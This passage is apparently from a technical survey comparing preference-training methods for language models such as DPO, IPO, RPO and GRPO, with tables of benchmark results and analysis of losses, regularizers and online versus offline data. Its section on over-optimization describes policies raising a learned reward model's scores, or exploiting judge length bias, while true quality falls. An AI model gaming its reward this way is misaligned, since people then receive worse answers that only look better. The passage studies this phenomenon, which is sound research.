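For any positive β, this loss has the same minimum as DPO, and its gradient starts at −½. As β approaches zero, it becomes −m/2, a straight line that keeps falling as the margin m widens. Under SGD, it is equivalent to DPO with the learning rate divided by β, so it should not produce better models than a well-tuned DPO run. Kruzhilov found no significant difference in benchmark scores over eight pairs of runs on HelpSteer3. The change makes β and the learning rate independent, but κ and s remain tied. Giving the regularizer its own coefficient requires a different loss, such as PRO's.

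For IPO, Kruzhilov reports the opposite dependence. A smaller β makes the first step larger because the loss (m − 1/(2β))² has an initial gradient of −1/β. This holds for that form of the loss, but Azar and colleagues' own algorithm multiplies this loss by β, so the initial gradient no longer depends on β.

| Loss | Initial gradient | At β = 0.01 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −β/2 | −0.005 | −0.05 |
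| Kruzhilov's version of DPO | −½ | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| IPO, ( m − 1/(2β) )² | −1/β | −100 | −10 |
| IPO, β( m − 1/(2β) )² | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| IPO in GPO's form, ( βm − 1 )² | −2β | −0.02 | −0.2 |

With SGD and a fixed learning rate, multiplying a loss by a constant changes training even though it doesn't change the optimum. Papers and code libraries treat the scaled and unscaled forms as interchangeable, but two implementations of IPO that differ only by such a factor can respond to a smaller β in opposite ways.

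### Other ways to divide the field

The data axis, one of three that Raheja and Pochhi use, captures differences that reward, regularizer and loss leave out. Offline and online DPO use the same reward, regularizer and loss, but online DPO collects comparisons of responses from its current policy. Their scheme can also accommodate methods that don't use pairs, such as KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), which learns from single responses labeled good or bad.

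Like reward and loss, regularization and data are not independent, although Raheja and Pochhi call their axes orthogonal. They note that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum, so until training reaches it, the data help determine how close the policy stays to the reference.

Their account of ΨPO also confuses two functions. They define the ΨPO objective as the average of a convex function Ψ of β times the margin, and credit the definition to Azar and colleagues. That formula is the GPO objective, and its convex function is the one Tang and colleagues call f.

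| | Ψ in ΨPO | f in GPO |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Preference probability | β times the margin |
| What it selects | The reward | The loss |
| Direction of training | Maximize | Minimize |
| For DPO | Log-odds, log( q / (1 − q) ) | log(1 + e^(−z)) |
| For IPO | Identity, q | (z − 1)² |

Azar and colleagues require Ψ never to decrease, which rules out both functions in the last column. Under Raheja and Pochhi's definition, nothing in IPO is an identity function, so its name no longer makes sense. Their definition also makes it harder to see that a logistic f and the log-odds Ψ can lead to different rewards, as they did in the four-response example with a cycle. Raheja and Pochhi describe KTO and SimPO as special cases of ΨPO, but neither fits their definition, since KTO doesn't use pairs and SimPO doesn't use a reference policy.

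*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compares only direct methods trained on fixed pairs. It classifies them by the score given to each response and by how the loss uses the two scores. The score is either the log-ratio or the log-odds of producing the response, log( π / (1 − π) ). The log-odds needs no reference policy. Here π is the response's average probability per token. Without averaging, 1 − π would be almost exactly 1 for any long response, and the log-odds would be almost equal to the log-probability.

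A pairwise loss depends on the difference between the two scores, and a pointwise loss pushes each score separately. This distinction captures something that the choice between a logistic and a squared loss does not. Suppose β = 0.1, and compare a policy whose log-ratios for the preferred and rejected responses are 5 and −5 with one whose log-ratios are −20 and −30. Both have a margin of 10, so DPO assigns them the same loss, although the second policy has made the preferred response far less likely than it was under the reference. Cal-DPO, which Gorbatovski and colleagues class as pointwise, adds squared penalties that pull the two log-ratios toward 1/(2β) and −1/(2β). Those penalties are zero for the first policy and 1,250 for the second. (Cal-DPO also contains a pairwise term, so the line between the two classes is not sharp.)

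Gorbatovski and colleagues' scheme also separates the two roles of β, as a KL coefficient and as a scale for the loss. ORPO and ASFT, two methods that use the log-odds score, originally had neither a reference policy nor a β. They add a β to both methods that multiplies the score inside the logistic function. Without a reference policy, this β can't be a KL coefficient, so it only scales the loss.

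DPO and IPO both apply a pairwise loss to log-ratios, so a study comparing pairwise with pointwise methods can reasonably group them together. That grouping can't explain why they respond differently to unanimous labels, because the difference depends on the reward and the loss.

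## What experiments on language models show

Few experiments on language models change only one of the three choices, so what a result supports depends on what the experimenters held fixed.

### Tuned losses on fixed preference pairs

In 2024, Tang and colleagues tested the six GPO losses with the same data and starting model. They trained summarization models with each loss for 20,000 steps, at values of β from 0.01 to 100 and two learning rates. Every 2,000 steps, they used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to compare the current policy's summaries with those of a fixed opponent.

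Quality rose at first, then fell as the policy moved further from the starting model in KL divergence. All six losses reached similar peaks at similar KL divergences, but at different values of β. The squared and truncated quadratic losses did best at a β of about 1, and the other four at about 10. The expansion around a margin of zero predicts that the best β differs by a factor of two between the squared (IPO) and logistic (DPO) losses, and is the same for the squared and exponential losses. The observed difference was about tenfold in both cases, so the expansion predicts the direction correctly for DPO and IPO but not the size.

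In a second test, a prompted PaLM-2 model compared the summaries with the reference model's. The losses again reached similar peaks, but each now did best at a β between 0.1 and 1. A β tuned for one evaluation may therefore work poorly in another. Comparing DPO and IPO at a single shared β mostly measures how strongly each one regularizes.

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran a larger comparison of eight direct methods on newer models. For chat, they fine-tuned each model on UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 conversations, then trained it for one pass on 61,135 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. They tried six values of β for DPO, from 0.001 to 0.1, and six for IPO, from 0.0007 to 0.1, each with several learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

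The table gives the best result for each method. For summaries, GPT-4o judged 500 comparisons between the policy's output and a validation set, and the result is the percentage the policy won. The chat result is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and the math result is the average accuracy on six problem sets. The last column covers four pointwise methods: APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT.

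| Model and task | Before preference training | DPO | IPO | Pointwise methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 35.6 | 91.2 | 91.4 | 87.2 to 92.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat | 5.0 | 11.4 | 11.2 | 10.3 to 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 10.3 | 26.8 | 28.2 | 20.8 to 23.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, math | 22.2 | 30.2 | 30.0 | 28.4 to 29.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, math | 24.0 | 32.8 | 32.3 | 30.8 to 31.0 |

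On AlpacaEval 2, DPO and IPO were never more than 1.4 points apart. The largest difference was IPO's lead on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the scores have a standard error of about 0.8 points, so chance could explain it. IPO had no clear lead on two other chat benchmarks. DPO scored 19.0 and IPO 19.1 on ArenaHard, and DPO scored 5.31 and IPO 5.22 on MT-Bench. ORPO and SimPO also came within the margin of error of DPO on AlpacaEval 2, so no method clearly beat DPO after tuning.

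These scores are somewhat too high because each comes from the best run in a grid, chosen by its score on the same benchmark that the table reports. Averaging each method's three best runs on the 8-billion-parameter model gives 26.2 for DPO and 27.1 for IPO. ORPO had the highest single score in that test, 28.3, but its three best runs averaged only 25.7, which suggests it is harder to tune.

### Why DPO and IPO may have tied

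The best β values allow a rough check of the claim that DPO needs about four times IPO's β. In the five settings in the table and a sixth with Mistral 7B, DPO's best β was 2 to 10 times IPO's, with a geometric mean ratio of 5.6. This is consistent with a factor of four but can't confirm it, because neighboring values in the search grids differed by up to a factor of five.

These settings also suggest why the two losses did equally well on chat. IPO's best β for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.001, which puts its target margin at 500. DPO's best β was 0.003, so its loss flattens very slowly as the margin grows. In Kruzhilov's runs with a similar method and a smaller model, the largest mean margin was about 150. At that margin, IPO's loss still has 70 percent of its initial slope, and DPO's has 78 percent. Both losses are therefore nearly straight lines over that range, and Adam cancels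 the difference in their scale.

If the margins in these runs were that size, the experiment hardly tested IPO's distinguishing property, its finite target. The protection against extreme margins that Azar and colleagues demonstrated with three responses would have had little effect. The math runs with Qwen 7B are a better test, because IPO's best β there was 0.05, which gives a target margin of 10. DPO and IPO still finished within 0.2 points of each other.

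Another experiment, in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), separates the loss from the reward more cleanly. A reward model with 340 billion parameters replaced human raters. It both labeled the training pairs and scored the trained policies, so a method could not look bad just because the benchmark measured something other than the training preferences. The paper's method, RPO, fits the gap in implicit reward between two responses to the gap in the reward model's scores. One version uses the squared difference between the two gaps. The other converts each gap to a Bradley–Terry probability and uses the KL divergence between them. Both versions have the same perfect fit, so they differ only in the loss.

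The experiments started from supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which also generated the training responses. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained policy's response to the starting model's.

| Offline method | Information used | 8B win rate | 70B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Which response won | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| SimPO | Which response won | 71.6% | 79.6% |
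| KTO | Which response won | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| RPO with KL divergence | Size of the reward gap | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| RPO with squared difference | Size of the reward gap | 63.3% | 72.1% |

The squared version did about six points worse at both sizes, so the loss mattered here. This may be because the two losses treat pairs with a clear winner differently. If the judge's gap is 5 and the policy's is 4, the predicted preferences are 99.3 and 98.2 percent, and the KL loss is small. It is 25 times larger if the judge's gap is 0 and the policy's is 1. The squared loss is the same in both cases, so when a policy can't fit every pair, the squared loss puts more weight on pairs the policy already ranks correctly.

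Sun and colleagues did not train IPO, so their results do not show that it is worse than DPO. IPO also has no unusually large gaps to fit, because in RPO's terms it is a squared loss with the same target for every pair. The results do show that knowing the size of the gap brought no benefit, since DPO saw only which response won and did about as well as the better version of RPO.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

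The difference between pairwise and pointwise losses is larger than the difference between DPO and IPO. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the four pairwise methods scored between 26.8 and 28.3 on AlpacaEval 2, and the four pointwise methods scored between 20.8 and 23.2. Gorbatovski and colleagues found the same separation on Mistral 7B and on math with Qwen 14B. The differences were slight on the smaller Llama model, and the two groups overlapped on Qwen 7B.

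A permutation test on the 8-billion-parameter results gives p = 0.014, or 1/70, which is the lowest value the test can produce because there are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. But the methods also differ in other ways, so the separation might have another cause. Two further experiments rule out some of the alternatives by using the same score in both kinds of loss. With AlphaPO's score, the pairwise loss reached 31.6 percent on math with Qwen 14B and the pointwise loss reached 29.2 percent. With f-DPO's forward KL score, the figures were 28.4 and 27.5 percent.

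The proposed explanation is that a pointwise method may use part of the network's capacity to adjust the average score of the responses to a prompt, because only pointwise losses change when both scores shift by the same amount. These averages don't affect which response ranks higher. To test this explanation, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained networks with one to eight hidden units on artificial data in which some prompts had higher scores than others. The methods did about equally well with one hidden unit. A gap between them appeared at three units and closed in networks with more than four. When scores didn't differ between prompts in this way, there was no gap at any size.

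That pattern resembles the results on language models, where the gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. The resemblance is suggestive, but nobody has measured how much of a language model's capacity goes into prompt averages, and the experimenters labeled the tasks by difficulty only after seeing the results.

The finding also seems to conflict with the results for PRO, which penalizes shared changes in the two responses' probabilities but still did slightly better than DPO in the PRO paper's tests. Whether such a penalty helps may depend on its form, but Gorbatovski and colleagues didn't test PRO.

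The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because both groups of methods might have improved with a wider range of learning rates. On the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate tested, 10^−6, while three of the four pointwise methods did best at the lowest, 3 × 10^−7.

### New responses and separate reward models

Two studies from 2024 showed that RLHF with PPO could outperform DPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu and colleagues found that well-tuned PPO beat the other methods they tried on dialogue and programming. Ivison and colleagues measured a smaller advantage for PPO, up to 2.5 percentage points on math and 1.2 in general domains. They found that better preference data made more difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points. In both studies, PPO had a separate reward model and also trained on new responses,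 so we can't tell which of these helped.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the source of the responses but kept the source of the labels the same. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For chat prompts, the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored several responses, and DPO trained on the best and worst. For math problems, a program checked the final answer, and DPO trained on one correct and one incorrect response.

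In the offline runs, the starting model wrote all the responses before training began. In the online runs, the policy wrote new ones at every step. In the intermediate runs, a separate copy of the policy wrote the responses, and the researchers updated that copy only every few steps. They also tested Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method derived from PPO. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses the group's average reward in place of a value function.

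In the table, the first two columns give accuracy on math. AlpacaEval 2 used a GPT-4 judge and ArenaHard used GPT-4o.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
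| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Switching from offline to online DPO raised the Math500 score by 5 points and the AlpacaEval 2 score by 30. Replacing online DPO with GRPO changed the math scores by less than a point, lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 8 points and raised the ArenaHard score by 4. On these tests, the source of the responses mattered more than the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning.

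The responses did not have to be completely new. On math, when the copy of the model that generated them was updated every 100 steps, accuracy on Math500 was 58.9 percent, as good as with updates at every step. On chat, updating the copy every 100 steps made training unstable. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, so 100 steps was about three passes over them.

Part of the improvement may come from the regularizer, because in some runs Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference policy along with the copy of the model that generated the responses. When they kept the reference fixed in online training on math, responses became very short and the reward on validation problems fell.

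Every method in these experiments could use the same reward model or answer checker. A developer with only preference pairs must first train a reward model. To test how much that matters, Sun and colleagues ran the KL version of RPO online with four responses per prompt, once with rewards from the true judge and once with rewards from a model trained on the judge's preference labels.

| Training | 8B win rate | 70B win rate |
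|---|---|---|
| Offline, rewards from the true judge | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| Online, rewards from the true judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Online, rewards from the learned model | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| Offline DPO, preference labels only | 70.5% | 81.7% |

Online training beat offline training when it used the true judge. With the learned reward model, online training barely improved on the starting model, and offline DPO did much better with the same kind of labels. This happened even though the true judge helped select the checkpoints in these runs, which should have protected the online policies from the worst effects of a bad reward model.

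These results reverse the order that Xu and Ivison and their colleagues found, and the most likely reason is the quality of the reward model. Sun and colleagues say that they did not study how best to train one. Their learned model may have been poor, which would agree with Shi and colleagues' theorem that DPO can do better when the reward model is the limiting factor. The results do not show that separate reward models are generally worse. Online training can amplify a reward model's errors, so its advantage depends on having a good reward model.

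Repeating offline training narrows its gap with online training. When Sun and colleagues generated new responses from the tuned 70-billion-parameter model, had the judge label them and trained again, its performance improved each round. The online version also improved, reaching a win rate of 93.8 percent on AlpacaEval prompts after three rounds, but its lead over the offline version shrank. They also reset the reference to the latest policy after each round.

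Using more responses per prompt made little difference in two studies. Increasing the number from two to four in offline RPO brought no clear gain. Lanchantin and colleagues paired every correct math answer with every incorrect one and found no substantial difference compared with using a single random pair.

### Over-optimization and the KL penalty

The drop in quality that Tang and colleagues saw at high KL divergence is called over-optimization. The policy keeps improving on its training signal, while the quality that signal is meant to measure gets worse.

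Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard account in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used one reward model as a stand-in for human raters and trained smaller ones on its labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the score from the original, which they called the gold reward. With reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the curve

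R(d) = d (a − b log d), where d = √KL( π || π_ref ),

and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve rises, reaches its highest point at d = exp(a/b − 1), and then falls. Larger reward models and more training labels reduced the problem.

They also found that adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at a given KL divergence. The penalty slowed the policy's movement along the same reward-KL curve, much as stopping early would. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

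Direct methods over-optimize too, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reported the same rise and fall in quality for DPO, IPO and SLiC, often before training had completed one pass over the data. In its experiments, as in those of Tang and colleagues, DPO runs with different values of β fell on roughly one curve of quality against KL divergence. A developer could therefore reach a given point on the curve with various combinations of β and training time. But β still mattered in practice, because the policy quickly passed the peak at 0.01 and had trouble reaching it at 100.

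Newer experiments show the same problem in larger models. In the runs that used a learned reward model, Sun and colleagues saw its scores keep rising while the true judge's scores fell. Lanchantin and colleagues found that a policy can also lose abilities that the reward does not measure. Online DPO on chat prompts alone raised their model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 32.0 to 62.8, with GPT-4o as the judge, but lowered its accuracy on Math500 from 47.4 to 35.0 percent. Training on chat and math together produced an AlpacaEval 2 score of 65.6 and a Math500 accuracy of 57.3 percent. Adding a reward for math prevented the loss in math and kept the gain in chat, which a stronger KL penalty probably could not have done.

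Experiments that change the regularizer are rarer. Gorbatovski and colleagues replaced the usual KL divergence in DPO with forward KL and kept the logistic pairwise loss. Average accuracy on math fell from 30.2 to 26.7 percent with Qwen 7B, and from 32.8 to 28.4 percent with Qwen 14B. They tuned the forward KL runs less thoroughly, trying two learning rates on the 7B model and one on the 14B model, compared with four for DPO. Still, a gap of about four points is large compared with the differences between DPO and the other pairwise methods.

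A plausible cause is that the implicit reward under forward KL is lopsided. Making the preferred response more likely can raise its reward by at most β, but making the rejected response less likely can lower its reward without limit. Training can therefore widen the gap between the two rewards much further by suppressing the rejected response than by promoting the preferred one.

Removing the reference policy did less harm. SimPO and ORPO have no reference, yet their best scores were close to those of DPO and IPO. The reference mainly made methods less likely to deteriorate when the learning rate or β was badly chosen. DPO and IPO also did better than the others when the supervised stage used only 1 to 5 percent of UltraChat, but this advantage disappears quickly with more data. With 10 percent, all the methods reached at least 95 percent of their full-data scores.

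### Automatic judges and response length

Most of these chat results depend on one language model's judgments of another's answers, and such judgments are biased. Lanchantin and colleagues found that Athene-RM-8B gave higher scores to long responses, so responses grew longer as online training on chat continued. To compensate, they chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward. AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate also corrects for length, but not for other features that raise a judge's ratings and that users may not like.

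The same chat-trained model shows that a win rate alone can be misleading when choosing a general assistant. It scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval 2, well above the 43.5 of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model almost nine times its size. But on Math500 it scored 35.0 percent, while the larger model scored 67.2 percent.

Benchmarks can also be too noisy to show a real difference. When Sun and colleagues compared two sets of training prompts, the judge's average reward was clearly higher for one set, but MT-Bench scores fluctuated too much to show which was better. Using the same judge for training and testing solves that problem, but any quirk the policy learns to exploit then counts as quality. This approach works well for finding which method best optimizes a given preference, but poorly for predicting which model people would prefer.

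DPO and IPO also had similar results on math problems with verifiable answers, which don't need a judge. But the largest model trained with IPO in these recent studies had 14 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter experiments didn't include IPO, and neither did the comparison of offline and online training.

### Published training recipes

In their published recipes, developers combine the methods according to the feedback available. Sun and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3, which was trained offline in repeated rounds on new human preference data, and NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, which was trained using online reinforcement learning with a strong reward model. They likewise recommend online training when a good reward model or an answer checker exists, and repeated offline rounds when the main resource is human labeling.

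The reasoning models of 2025 mostly fall into the first group, since a program can check the answer to a math or coding problem. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO and a KL coefficient of 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's, and replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps. *DAPO* (Yu and colleagues, 2025), a variant of GRPO, has no KL penalty. Its developers reasoned that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 (2025) with DPO and then with reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and reported that leaving out the penalty caused neither over-optimization nor instability.

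None of these recipes uses IPO, and how they treat the KL penalty depends on the kind of reward. A main reason for the penalty is that a learned reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the reference. That reason largely disappears when the reward comes from a program that checks the final answer, because the program stays as accurate. It still applies to chat, where no such program exists.
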